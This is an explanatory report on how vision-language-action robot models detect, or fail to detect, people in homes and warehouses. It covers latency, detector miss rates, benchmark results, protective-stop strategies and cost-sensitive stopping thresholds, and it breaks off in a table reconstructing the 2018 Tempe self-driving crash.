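# Vision-language-action models near people in homes and warehouses

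## What is a vision-language-action model, and where do robots that use one meet people?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot movements. If someone tells a robot running a VLA to clean up a kitchen, it can pick up a cup and carry it to the sink, even though no programmer wrote out those motions. A VLA is a kind of policy, which in robotics means a learned rule that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. In *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) identify the turning point for VLAs as RT-2, a Google DeepMind model that generated robot movements the way a language model generates words.

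Industrial robots have mostly worked behind fences, repeating one task. VLAs are appealing because the same robot can take on many tasks in places that nobody rearranged for it, such as a warehouse aisle or a family kitchen. People use those places too, and someone may walk up behind the robot or reach into the box it is emptying. An arm strong enough to lift a crate can break a person's wrist. Engineers have established ways of protecting people from robots, but they developed them for machines with fixed tasks and programs that a person can read.

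### From camera image to joint movement

Li and colleagues describe three parts that current VLAs share. A visual encoder turns each camera image into numerical vectors, one for each patch of the image. A language backbone, a large network like those behind chatbots, combines those vectors with the instruction and often with the robot's joint positions. An action decoder then turns the result into commands for the robot.

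Developers first train the encoder and the backbone on images and text from the web. They then train the model on demonstrations, many of them recordings of people steering a robot by remote control. This second stage, behaviour cloning, adjusts the network to minimise

−E[ Σₜ log π(aₜ | o₁…oₜ, ℓ) ]

where aₜ is the demonstrator's action at time t, o₁…oₜ are the images and joint readings up to then, ℓ is the instruction, π is the policy and E is the average over all demonstrations. In words, the network should give high probability to whatever the demonstrator did. No term in the formula refers to people. If a VLA slows down near a bystander, it has picked that up from demonstrators who did the same, or carried something over from its web training.

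Most recent VLAs output an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that the robot carries out before the next output. *AdaVLA* (2026) reports that π0.5, a widely used VLA, takes about 954 milliseconds to produce one output on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer small enough to mount on a robot. That is too slow to compute each command separately for an arm that needs one every 20 milliseconds. Chunks help because one pass through the large network produces many commands, as *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) explains. The robot usually discards the end of each chunk. In an example from *VLALagBench* (2026), it executes the first five of ten actions and then switches to a newer chunk.

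Many decoders produce the chunk by flow matching. In training, the developer takes a demonstrated chunk A and random noise ε of the same shape, and mixes them as (1 − τ)ε + τA, with τ between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. On the robot, the network starts from fresh noise and follows its predictions for a few steps to produce a usable chunk. The 552-billion-parameter model in *ScaleVLA* (2026) takes four such steps and runs its backbone only once per chunk. Because the starting noise differs each time, the same scene can yield different movements on different runs. One trial in which the robot avoids a bystander is therefore weak evidence that it will do so in the next.

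Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, document a current model from the company Physical Intelligence in enough detail to follow one cycle:

1. The robot supplies images from a front camera and a camera on each wrist. Mobile robots add a rear camera; the fixed ones have none. The model can also use up to six earlier frames per camera, one second apart.
2. A backbone of 4 billion parameters processes the images together with the instruction and the joint positions.
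3. An action decoder of 860 million parameters outputs 50 steps of movement. At 50 steps a second, that is one second of motion.
4. The robot executes 15 or 25 of those steps, and a newer chunk then replaces the rest.
5. A PD controller moves the joints. This is a simple feedback loop that pushes each joint towards its target, harder the further off it is, and damps the motion. It uses no camera.

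Computing the newer chunk also takes time. In asynchronous execution, which *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) sets out formally, the robot keeps moving along the old chunk in the meantime. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 to cope with delays of up to 240 milliseconds. Suppose a person steps into view just after the camera takes the picture for one chunk. The model may not use another picture for half a second, and the movements based on it may start 0.24 seconds after that. For about three quarters of a second, the person's presence cannot affect the path that the policy has chosen. That figure is calculated from the published design, and nobody measured it with a person in front of the robot. The delay is longer on the UR5e arms, which are much heavier than the team's other arms. The team ran them at 20 steps a second, so 25 steps last 1.25 seconds.

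Humanoids split the work differently because they have to balance. Figure's *Helix*, the first VLA from a US humanoid maker, uses a 7-billion-parameter vision-language network that runs 7 to 9 times a second. It passes a summary of the scene to a much smaller policy, which sets targets for the upper body 200 times a second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* extends the fast policy to the legs and adds a third network below it, which handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second.

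| Layer | π0.7 | Helix and Helix 02 | Does it receive camera images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language network | 2 to 3.3 times a second, once per chunk | 7 to 9 times a second (first Helix) | Yes |
| Movement targets | 50 a second (20 on UR5e arms) | 200 a second | π0.7: one set of images per chunk. Helix: yes, continually |
| Joint control | PD controller | 1,000 times a second (Helix 02) | No |

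Helix's fast policy receives fresh images, so it can respond sooner than a robot in the middle of a chunk of actions, but its 200 Hz rate doesn't mean it reacts in five milliseconds. Figure pretrained that policy's visual network entirely in simulation before training it on about 500 hours of demonstrations. The slow network holds what the system learned from the web about how people look and behave. The fastest layer in Helix 02 uses only joint positions and the body's motion, so it can keep the robot upright without any information about who is standing next to it.

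### The older chain of perception, planning and control

Before VLAs, engineers built robot software as a chain of separate modules with hand-tuned interfaces, and most still do. In *Vision-language-action models are the next leap in autonomous robotics*, Shinde (2026) gives the usual assessment that this design works for simple, well-defined tasks but struggles when surroundings change or instructions are vague.

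The chain is convenient for bystander safety because its perception module lists people as separate objects, with entries such as "person, 2 metres ahead, moving left at 1 metre per second". The planner uses the entry to route the arm around the person, and the controller follows the route. After a near miss, an engineer can check the log to see whether the detector missed the person or the planner failed to avoid someone who was on the list. The engineer can also run the detector on ten thousand recorded scenes and count how many people it misses.

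An end-to-end policy may contain no entry labelled "person". In the first Helix, the only information the slow network passes on about the scene is a single vector of numbers. A person in the room may well change those numbers, but an engineer cannot tell from the vector whether the network registered anyone. Figure describes the vector as holding the task-relevant information, and a bystander is seldom relevant to a task such as unloading a dishwasher. π0.7 does have intermediate outputs that a human can read. It generates a short text for the next subtask, such as "open the fridge door", and pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. Both outputs describe the goal and do not record who is nearby.

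A conventional detector also misses people, but someone can find and count its misses. Builders can add a people detector to a VLA too. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which a separate reasoning model directs the VLA, detects people nearby and brings the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close. Engineers can log these detections, but the detector is now a large learned model itself. Parada's evidence for it is an improved score on benchmarks of human proximity, which doesn't give a rate of dangerous failures.

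### Hazard, risk and protective functions

Safety engineers use "hazard" and "risk" in a narrow sense. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a swinging arm, a closing gripper, or a crate that might fall. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. A robot arm is the same hazard wherever it stands, but it poses little risk in a locked cell and much more in an aisle where workers pass every minute.

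*What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives an example of why a high success rate may not be reassuring. A robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. Most will presumably be dropped parcels or missed grasps. The risk to people depends on how many mistakes happen while someone is within reach, which a task success rate doesn't measure.

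A safety function is a machine function whose failure would raise the risk of injury. Stopping when a person comes too close is a safety function, but folding a shirt is not, because a failure would only leave the shirt creased. An automatic stop to protect a person is called a protective stop, and the robot can resume afterward. An emergency stop, by contrast, requires a person to press a red button.

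Two main methods protect people who share a space with a working robot. Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) keeps the robot far enough from a person to stop from its current speed before contact. Power and force limiting (PFL) allows contact but keeps its force and pressure below set limits for each part of the body. SSM depends on detecting the person, while force limits can hold even when no sensor has detected anyone. This makes PFL useful for a robot whose policy has no explicit record of people, but it also restricts how fast and how heavy the robot can be.

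### Where these robots work in late 2026

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, publishes the most-cited counts. According to IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), suppliers sold about 117,500 transport and logistics robots in 2025, which was 47% of all professional service robots. They also sold about 7,000 full-size humanoids (taller than 140 centimetres). The true totals are probably higher, because the counts come from a sample of 238 suppliers and IFR does not scale them up to the whole industry. For comparison, 5 million industrial robots are in use worldwide, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

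It is less clear where the 7,000 humanoids went. IFR's release describes them as intended for commercial and professional uses beyond research and entertainment. CNA's *Around 7,000 humanoid robots sold in 2025* (2026), also citing IFR, reports that institutions and companies bought most of them to develop and improve AI models. These descriptions are hard to reconcile. If CNA's is right, many of these robots have so far been mainly around engineers who are familiar with them. Numbers are rising fast. Rachman and colleagues cite about 2,500 humanoids shipped in 2024 and a projection of around 82,000 for 2026, though these figures may not cover the same machines as IFR's.

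Humanoids are starting to work among the employees of companies other than their makers, mainly in warehouses. The logistics company GXO is putting robots from Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, into two more US warehouses, according to an October report by Peachey (2026), *Humanoid robot deployment expands to two more GXO warehouses*. *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) reports that GXO also plans to trial Apptronik's Apollo in picking, packing and sorting alongside its staff from 2027, and to deploy up to 1,000 of the robots over four years if the trials succeed. In China, humanoids began working on parcel-sorting lines in Guangzhou this summer, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots introduced to Guangzhou parcel-sorting lines for 24/7 operations* (2026).

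A humanoid robot does not necessarily run a VLA. IFR sorts robots by application, so its figures do not measure how many run one. Most of the 117,500 logistics robots move goods, presumably with conventional navigation software, and Rachman and colleagues note that most robots in use still belong to an earlier, single-purpose generation. Google has run Gemini Robotics 2 on Apptronik's Apollo 2, but the robots at GXO may run different software.

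The list of confirmed commercial uses of VLAs is much shorter. Physical Intelligence quotes a partner company that packs e-commerce orders at customers' sites using Physical Intelligence's models, and that has moved through three generations of them, from π0 to π0.6. Google offers its newest VLA only to early-access partners. The first humanoids for homes are on sale. Ai and colleagues collected training data in real households and tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in that data. Figure has shown Helix 02 emptying and reloading a dishwasher for four minutes without help. The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that the company gave no error rate or number of attempts.

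The share of robots' work that people still do by remote control is unknown. In its release, the IFR describes most humanoid applications as specialised and adds that they "often require human teleoperation", but gives no percentage. Parada likewise writes that most robots are either pre-programmed or teleoperated, without giving the share of each. This matters for any safety claim because a remote operator watches the camera feed and can hold the arm still when a child runs in. A thousand hours without an injury under remote control are therefore weak evidence about the safety of the same robot when its policy runs alone.

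## How does a robot fail to notice or recognise a person?

A remote operator who sees a child run into the room immediately recognises that it is a child and knows roughly how far away the child is. A robot working alone has to get this information from its sensors and software, and this can go wrong in four ways.

- The person is out of view. A mobile robot backs out of a warehouse aisle while a picker crouches behind it to tie a shoe. The robot's cameras point forward and at its gripper, so no image contains her.
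- The person is in view, but the software detects nobody. A worker stands still behind a loaded pallet, side-on to the robot and visible only from the waist up.
- The software takes the person for something else. To a robot tidying the floor, a child lying under a blanket is a cushion. A hand reaching into a bin is one more item to pick up.
- The software recognises the person but gets the distance or motion wrong. A kitchen robot carrying a hot pan places a woman two metres away when she is 80 centimetres away and walking towards it.

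The four failures need different remedies. A rear camera would help the picker but not the child under the blanket. An end-to-end VLA may not record which failure occurred, and all four can look the same from outside because the arm keeps moving. Much of the evidence below therefore comes from people detectors, or from vision-language models (networks that answer questions about images) tested in isolation. VLAs contain similar networks, so they probably share some of these weaknesses, but this is an inference.

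### Out of view

Builders place a robot's cameras where the task needs them. In *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put one camera on each wrist of a two-armed robot and angled a third forward. These cameras cover the table and a person on the far side of it, but not someone who approaches the robot from behind. A wrist camera also moves with the hand, so when the gripper reaches into a bin, the bin's contents fill the image and anyone leaning over the edge is out of view.

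The simulated robot in *Tripwire* (Chen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) has two front cameras and one on the wrist. To let a supervising AI agent look in every direction, the team had to add two wide-angle cameras to the robot's back.

This is an old difficulty. *DROW* (2016), which presents a detector for wheelchairs and walking frames in laser-scanner data, points out that covering a single scanner's field of view would take many cameras. But such a scanner measures distances in one flat plane. If that plane is at shin height, the scanner can detect legs in any direction it covers and still miss an arm reaching in above.

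### In view but missed

A people detector draws boxes around possible people in an image and gives each box a confidence score between 0 and 1. The builder picks a threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it. Raising the threshold makes the robot less likely to stop for a coat stand it mistakes for a person, but more likely to miss people.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) reports how often eight detectors missed pedestrians in street images from 31 European cities. The images contained 194,909 pedestrians. A person counted as found if the area shared by the detector's box and the true box was at least half the total area the two boxes covered, which is an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5. With a confidence threshold of 0.25, below which detections are discarded, the detectors missed 22.5% of people on average, from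 5.6% for the best to 41.9% for the worst. The confidence threshold mattered as much as the choice of detector. The small version of YOLOv12, a general-purpose model, missed 6% of people with no threshold and 62% with a threshold of 0.75.

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) compared eight detectors on four datasets. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the detector missed significantly more children than adults.

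| Who the detectors miss more often | Compared with | Extra misses, in percentage points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a hip, knee or ankle hidden | Same joint visible | 21.1 | Khoshkdahan and colleagues |
| People with a shoulder, elbow or wrist hidden | Same joint visible | 12.2 | Khoshkdahan and colleagues |
| People with an eye, ear or nose hidden | Same feature visible | 4.7 | Khoshkdahan and colleagues |
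| People with legs straight and together | Legs apart or bent | 6.8 | Khoshkdahan and colleagues |
| People seen from the side | Seen from behind | 6.3 | Khoshkdahan and colleagues |
| People with straight arms | An elbow bent | 4.9 | Khoshkdahan and colleagues |
| Children | Adults | 20.1 | *Bias Behind the Wheel* |

Several of these conditions apply to the worker behind the pallet. His legs are hidden, he is side-on, and he is standing still, which usually means his legs are together. The figures for separate joints can't be summed, because an obstacle that hides a knee generally hides the ankle too. The gap is also much smaller with a better detector. When a knee was hidden, the miss rate rose by about 33 percentage points for the small YOLOv12 and about 7 for Cascade R-CNN, the most accurate of the eight detectors.

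*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that all 24 of the best-performing detectors of that time missed children more often than adults. It suggests this is because children are small in the image, few of them appear in the training data, and they run, play and bend down to pick things up. Size should matter less in a home, where a child a metre from the camera fills plenty of the image, but that child may be crawling or half under a table.

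There is less evidence on skin tone. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors had 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light. They also note that the most recent comparison by age, gender and skin tone used fewer than 5,000 hand-labelled pedestrians per dataset. Neither their study nor that comparison measured the effect of clothing, although a long coat or a high-visibility vest changes how a person appears in a camera image.

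These miss rates all come from street images, mostly of people some distance away, so they should not be read as rates for robots. A robot in a kitchen may have only a torso in view. The effect of hidden legs is the most likely to hold indoors, where counters, beds and pallets often hide people's legs.

### Taken for something else

If a robot stops for every kind of person, it does no harm for its software to mislabel a wheelchair user as a person with a walking frame, but if the software labels either of them a chair, the robot may not stop.

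For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) collected about 28,000 images of people with canes, walking frames and wheelchairs, sorted them into nine categories, and trained seven detectors on them. The best detector reached a mean average precision of 49.5%. This score combines how many people a detector finds, how closely its boxes fit them and whether it picks the right category, so 49.5% does not mean that the detector missed half the people. The detector in *DROW*, which used laser data, often confused walking frames with wheelchairs.

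Unlike many others, these detectors were trained on mobility aids. The people in the images were graduate students acting as users of these aids, filmed in a car park from a four-metre pole. Someone who has used a walking frame for years may hold themselves quite differently, and a robot's camera would be much lower.

Hands are a separate problem because a robot may see a hand in a bin without seeing the rest of the person. The closest measurement comes from *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight VLAs in simulation. In one group of tasks, the robot arm had to get past a human hand holding an object. The models were first trained on collision-free demonstrations, some of which included such hands. In the hardest version, with unfamiliar objects and hand postures, π0.5 completed the task in 51% of runs and collided in 10%. In most of the remaining runs, it failed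 to finish. A conventional planner that received the exact position of every object had no collisions and an 87% success rate, so a safe path usually existed. The results do not show whether π0.5 failed to detect the hand or detected it and passed too close.

None of these datasets has a category for a child lying on the floor or someone kneeling behind a pallet. If a detector never trained on such views, they are out-of-distribution inputs, meaning sensor data unlike its training data, and its accuracy on them is unknown. The detector can still return a high-confidence label, so some builders add a monitor to flag unfamiliar images.

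### The right person at the wrong distance

*Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tested whether vision-language models can detect when a robot is touching someone or about to. Google relies on a similar judgement in Gemini Robotics 2, whose reasoning model monitors for people nearby.

The TouchSafeBench benchmark consists of 2,940 simulated episodes in which a person and a Spot robot with an arm share an indoor space. In half of them, the robot follows a walking person. In the other half, the robot and the person both move objects around. The simulator records every contact, so the correct answers do not depend on anyone's judgement.

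The models had two tasks, each with 450 clips of three frames. In the recognition task, they had to classify the robot as safe, in contact with its surroundings (such as a wall or furniture), or in contact with a person. In the warning task, they had to predict whether either kind of contact would happen within a second. Some of the safe clips were near misses, in which the person was less than 1.5 metres away but no contact followed.

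The main score is Macro-F1. Take the answer "contact with a person". Precision is the share of the model's "contact with a person" answers that were right, and recall is the share of real contacts with a person that it caught. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three possible answers. Random guessing would score about 33%. A model that always answered "safe" would be right on a third of the clips but score only 17%, because its F1 for both kinds of collision would be zero.

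The team tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google model with extra training in spatial reasoning for robots. All three date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer models may do better. There were three viewpoint set-ups:

- Onboard views came from a camera on the robot's arm and another on the person's head. Few workers or residents wear a camera, so a real robot would usually have less to go on.
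- All views added two external cameras, one showing the robot and one the person.
- The top-down set-up replaced the camera images with a map of both paths.

GPT-5.5 had the highest recognition score of any model, 56% with all camera views. A human expert scored 74% with the same views. With only the onboard views, the expert scored 58% and GPT-5.5 scored 51%, so poor camera placement accounts for much of the difficulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest warning score of any model, 51%, compared with 75% for the expert with all views. The human scores come from one annotator, who saw the all-views clips last and may have improved with practice.

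Averaged across the tests, the models recognised only 39% of the clips in which the robot was touching a person and 21% of those showing contact with the surroundings. The figure for touching a person matters most to a bystander, but it is not visible in the overall average.

The team tested whether depth images, which record the distance to each point in the scene, would help. They compared nine visual inputs using the onboard views: ordinary colour images, four kinds of depth image, and each of those four paired with the colour images. The depth was either exact or predicted by a model, and each version was shown either plain or colour-coded. The table gives Macro-F1 in per cent for the inputs with exact depth, recognition first and warning second.

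| Input | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour images | 50.9 / 41.1 | 46.8 / 48.0 | 49.6 / 42.3 |
| Colour images plus depth | 51.4 / 40.9 | 48.9 / 48.1 | 46.4 / 42.7 |
| Depth only | 38.3 / 41.7 | 45.7 / 49.1 | 42.3 / 44.2 |
| Colour-coded depth only | 32.0 / 46.3 | 44.5 / 51.2 | 30.8 / 38.0 |
| Colour images plus colour-coded depth | 44.7 / 40.1 | 45.6 / 50.8 | 43.6 / 39.8 |

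Adding plain depth to colour images made no clear difference, given that each score is uncertain by about five points either way. Colour-coded depth on its own raised the warning scores of two models and lowered recognition for all three, though some of these changes were small. Predicted depth did not solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues argue that the models had no way to connect a depth value to the robot's body. To use "0.4 metres from the camera", a model needs information about where the camera sits on the robot and how far the rest of the robot sticks out.

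The models also raised many false alarms. With onboard colour images, GPT-5.5 warned of a collision in 77% of near misses and Gemini Robotics-ER in 34%. The top-down map cut these rates to 34% and 6%, but made the models worse at recognising contact that was already happening.

To check that the simulation was not the cause, the team gave GPT-5.5 real recordings of a wheeled robot among walking people, with distances measured by motion capture. Asked whether the robot and the person wearing the camera were within a metre of each other, the model was right on 26 of 50 clips, no better than chance. It missed 8 of the 25 close encounters and raised false alarms on 16 of the other 25 clips. Its answers almost always matched its own distance estimates, but those estimates correlated only weakly with the true distances (0.24). The model estimated less than one metre in 6 of 20 frames where the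 true distance was over two metres. It did better at predicting an approach, with 66% correct, probably because those frames were half a second apart and showed the movement. The sample is small, and the camera was on the person's head, not on the robot.

In *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?*, Rudas and Kuzmenko (2026) tested whether three small open models could use images from a robot's own camera to judge proxemic risk, the danger or discomfort that comes from closeness. They sorted 1,243 images by hand into four levels: high (222 images), moderate (407), low (299) and minimum (315). High meant that a collision or discomfort was unavoidable without immediate action. They then asked the models to pick the level, before and after fine-tuning on 200 other images.

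| Model | Weighted F1 before → after | Share of high-danger images caught, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5, 4 billion parameters | 0.228 → 0.230 | 2.6% → 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 0.219 → 0.234 | 39.5% → 44.0% |
| SmolVLM2, 2.2 billion | 0.212 → 0.227 | 1.6% → 5.5% |

Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for each level in proportion to how common that level is. Random guessing scores 0.25, so every model did slightly worse than chance, even after fine-tuning. The "after" figures come from each model's last training round, which was the first for InternVL and the second for the other two. With a more detailed prompt, one version of Qwen identified 79% of high-danger images, but only by also labelling many other images as high-danger.

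Each model also had to draw a box around the person. In Qwen's best results, its boxes had an average IoU of 0.488 with the true ones when it correctly labelled an image as high danger, and a nearly identical 0.464 when it missed the danger. A correct warning was therefore little evidence that the model had located the person. These models are small, but so is the 4-billion-parameter backbone of π0.7. Fifty training images per level is also very few, and a larger set might have helped more.

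Any error in distance comes on top of the robot's reaction delay, during which the gap may go on shrinking.

### What is particular to VLAs

Chen and colleagues added a simulated person to 168 kitchen scenes and ran four learned policies, three of them VLAs. The person mopped across the robot's route, moved objects, closed the fridge, or chopped vegetables nearby. Any contact with the person counted as failure. The strongest policy, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, succeeded in 61.9% of scenes without the person and 20.8% with them, and it touched the person in about half of all episodes. Its success rate was still only 23.8% in scenes where the person was in the robot's view, working within a metre of it without disturbing the task.

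There are three common explanations for such results, and researchers have tested them to very different degrees.

One reason a robot fails to notice or recognise a person is that few people appear in its training demonstrations. Song and colleagues write that developers usually collect robot data with nobody else present, though they do not count how often. They trained π0.5 and another VLA, GR00T N1.6, on demonstrations of the same tasks with and without a person in the workspace, and ran 20 trials for each combination of task, model and training data. Training with a person present helped most on tasks where human and robot worked side by side, and collisions were the main failure on those tasks. These results cover only two models and a handful of tasks.

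Another explanation is that the policy attends only to the task object. In *Bridging Embodiment Gaps*, Su, Meo and colleagues (2025) let a person move freely around two robot arms running VLAs. They report that the person had "zero influence" as long as nobody covered or interrupted the workspace, and they present this as robustness. It is robustness for the task of putting an orange on a plate, but it also means the arms would have moved the same way if the person had not been there. The result is consistent with the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the check was informal, with no trial count and no measurement of what the networks attended to.

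The last explanation is that the cameras on the robot's wrist and front see too little. A robot's specifications show whether this is true, but its contribution to collisions is harder to determine. Chen and colleagues gave the supervising agent the two rear cameras and left the policies with their original views. When the agent could also write small programs that watched for people and interrupted the policy, the share of episodes without contact rose from 61.3% to 81.3%, counting only scenes that were solvable without the person. The agent had the same cameras in both cases, so the gain came from checking them while the robot moved. The simulation paused while the agent and the monitoring model computed, which would not happen in a real kitchen. No policy received the rear views, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the collisions a wider view would have prevented.

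## What should a robot do when it cannot tell whether something is a person?

If a robot's software cannot reliably tell a child under a blanket from a cushion, its builders have to decide in advance how the robot treats things it cannot identify. The four broad options are to have the robot recognise people and react to them, to have it treat every unidentified object as a person, to let it move only through space that its sensors show to be empty, or to make it so light, slow and soft that recognition matters less. Many robots combine several of these.

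### Four answers

Agility Robotics' newest humanoid, Digit 5, relies on recognizing people. Earlier Digits had to work behind barriers, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Digit 5 uses AI and new sensors to detect people nearby, then stops or sits down if it needs to avoid a collision. In Pearl's *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (2026), Agility's technology chief says the response depends on "exactly what sort of human presence is detected". Digit 5 can also step out of someone's way or stand still while they pass, according to Tangermann's *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (2026). Removing the barriers makes commercial sense because a warehouse with 150 robots has no room for a walled cell around each one.

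A robot that relies on recognizing people loses little working time, since it can run at full speed while nobody is near, but every person the detector misses is unprotected. Agility's 65,000 hours of operation are little evidence of how well Digit 5 detects people. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, written before the launch, says that every humanoid the company had deployed worked behind physical barriers.

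A robot that treats every unidentified object as a person doesn't need to label what it detects. It only needs a laser scanner or depth camera to register something solid within reach. Safety scanners on factory vehicles have long worked this way, stopping the vehicle for a pallet just as they do for a leg. Some safety filters for learned policies similarly treat everything except the task object as an obstacle. This approach protects the child under the blanket, but the robot also has to keep clear of every cushion.

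This rule still fails if the sensor registers nothing. Clara Vu, co-founder of Veo Robotics, explains in Automation World's *Collaborative Robot Safety* that infrared depth sensors do not always detect dark fabric, so a sleeve may not appear in the data. Veo's FreeMove system, which monitors industrial arms with sensors around the edge of the work area, therefore classifies space as empty, occupied or unknown. Space counts as empty only if the sensors detect something behind it. The system treats unknown space as occupied, including space hidden behind the arm, where a worker might be reaching in. Robotics 24/7's *Veo Robotics Obtains ISO Safety Certification for FreeMove* reports that the testing company TÜV Rheinland certified the system, so a rule based on confirming that space is empty can pass a formal safety assessment, at least with fixed sensors all around a fixed robot.

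Mobile robots see less, and the space they can see keeps changing. The robot in *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) plans routes only inside space it has found to be free. If its goal is out of sight, it drives to the edge of that space and plans again from there. The statistical guarantee on its obstacle detector covers only objects in view, so the planner must account for hidden ones.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *OcclusionCBF*, let a robot move more freely by limiting how far a hidden person could have come. Their method takes every region the robot cannot see and enlarges it on all sides by

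v·s + r

where v is the highest speed they allow for, s is the time ahead and r is a margin for the size of the robot and the person. With a walking speed of 1.5 metres per second and a margin of half a metre, the danger area one second from now reaches two metres out from a blind corner. The robot must always have a backup manoeuvre available, such as braking or backing away, that keeps it out of the growing area. The filter changes the robot's command as little as it can while preserving that manoeuvre, so the robot slows before the corner and not after someone appears. In simulations and on real hardware, this completed more runs than methods that react only to visible obstacles. The guarantee covers only people who move no faster than v. A running child exceeds a walking limit, and a limit set for running children slows the robot at every corner.

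A robot arm cannot follow the empty-space rule completely, because to pick something out of a deep bin, it has to reach into space that its cameras may not see.

The remaining option is to make collisions less harmful, for example by power and force limiting. This requires no detector, but it limits performance. Collaborative arms are typically smaller, slower and less precise than industrial ones, according to The Robot Report. Vu says Veo keeps people and robots apart instead because separation puts fewer limits on tools, speed and payload. A soft arm also would not protect someone if the robot dropped a heavy crate on them, and Digit 5 can lift 50 pounds (23 kilograms).

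### How likely must a person be before the robot stops?

Suppose a robot is about to move through the place where an unidentified object lies. Let p be the probability that the object is a person, H the harm of carrying on if it is, and S the cost of a needless stop if it isn't. Carrying on has an expected cost of pH, and stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p)S. The robot should stop when

pH > (1 − p)S, which is the same as p > S / (S + H)

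In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) gives the general rule of choosing the option with the lowest expected loss, even if another description of the object is more likely. If an unnecessary stop has a loss of S = 1 and failing to stop for a person has a loss of H = 100,000, the robot should stop whenever the chance of a person is above about 1 in 100,000. A robot that is 99.99% sure an object is a cushion should therefore still stop if the other 0.01% is the chance that it is a person.

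Such a high value of H is easy to defend. If a needless stop takes ten seconds, 100,000 of them add up to 278 hours, or less than twelve days of round-the-clock work by one robot. Few parents would accept a serious injury to a child to save that much robot time. But H is an average over everything that might happen if the robot carries on, and most contacts with a slow, padded arm would cause no injury. The threshold depends heavily on such differences, as these invented values show.

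| Situation | H | S | Stop if the chance of a person exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, heavy arm | 100,000 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Slow, padded arm | 100 | 1 | 1 in 100 |
| Fast, heavy arm, where each stop ruins a batch of goods | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

The calculation needs a true probability, but detectors output scores. Teaching slides from SLDS LMU, a statistics group in Munich, list knowledge of the true probabilities among the rule's assumptions. Zadrozny and Elkan (2001) note that in many applications both the costs and the probabilities have to be estimated.

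An estimate as low as 1 in 100,000 is very hard to check. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100,000 objects with a certain score are people, a tester needs about 300,000 independent examples with that score, none of them a person. Ten thousand frames of the same living room are not independent examples. A detector can be good at ranking likely people above unlikely ones but still be unable to reliably distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000, because the difference has almost no effect on its training. The pedestrian detectors that Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested used a score threshold of 0.25. If those scores were probabilities, that threshold would be 25,000 times too high for the fast arm.

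A label such as "cushion" can help only if the detector very rarely gives it to a person. If 1 in 100 of the soft heaps on a living-room floor is a child, then by Bayes' rule, the chance that a heap labelled "cushion" is a child falls below 1 in 100,000 only if the detector is less than about a thousandth as likely to give that label to a child as to a real cushion. In a warehouse where only 1 in 10,000 box-sized objects is a crouching person, being a tenth as likely to label a person "box" as a real box is enough to reach the same threshold. Controlling who can enter an area may therefore reduce the risk more than improving the detector, but a family cannot restrict access to its kitchen in this way.

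This suggests that a label alone should make a robot more cautious, but not less. If the label is "person", the robot should slow down early and leave more room. It should pass close to a "cushion" at full speed only if something else supports the label, such as knowledge that nobody can enter the area. When the robot must touch an object to do its task, it can't keep its distance, so it has to limit its speed and force in case the object is a person.

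### The crash in Tempe

The best documented case of a machine acting on the wrong label is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs what the software recorded.

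| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Staying still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Staying still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Staying still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Staying still, partly in the car's lane |
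| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

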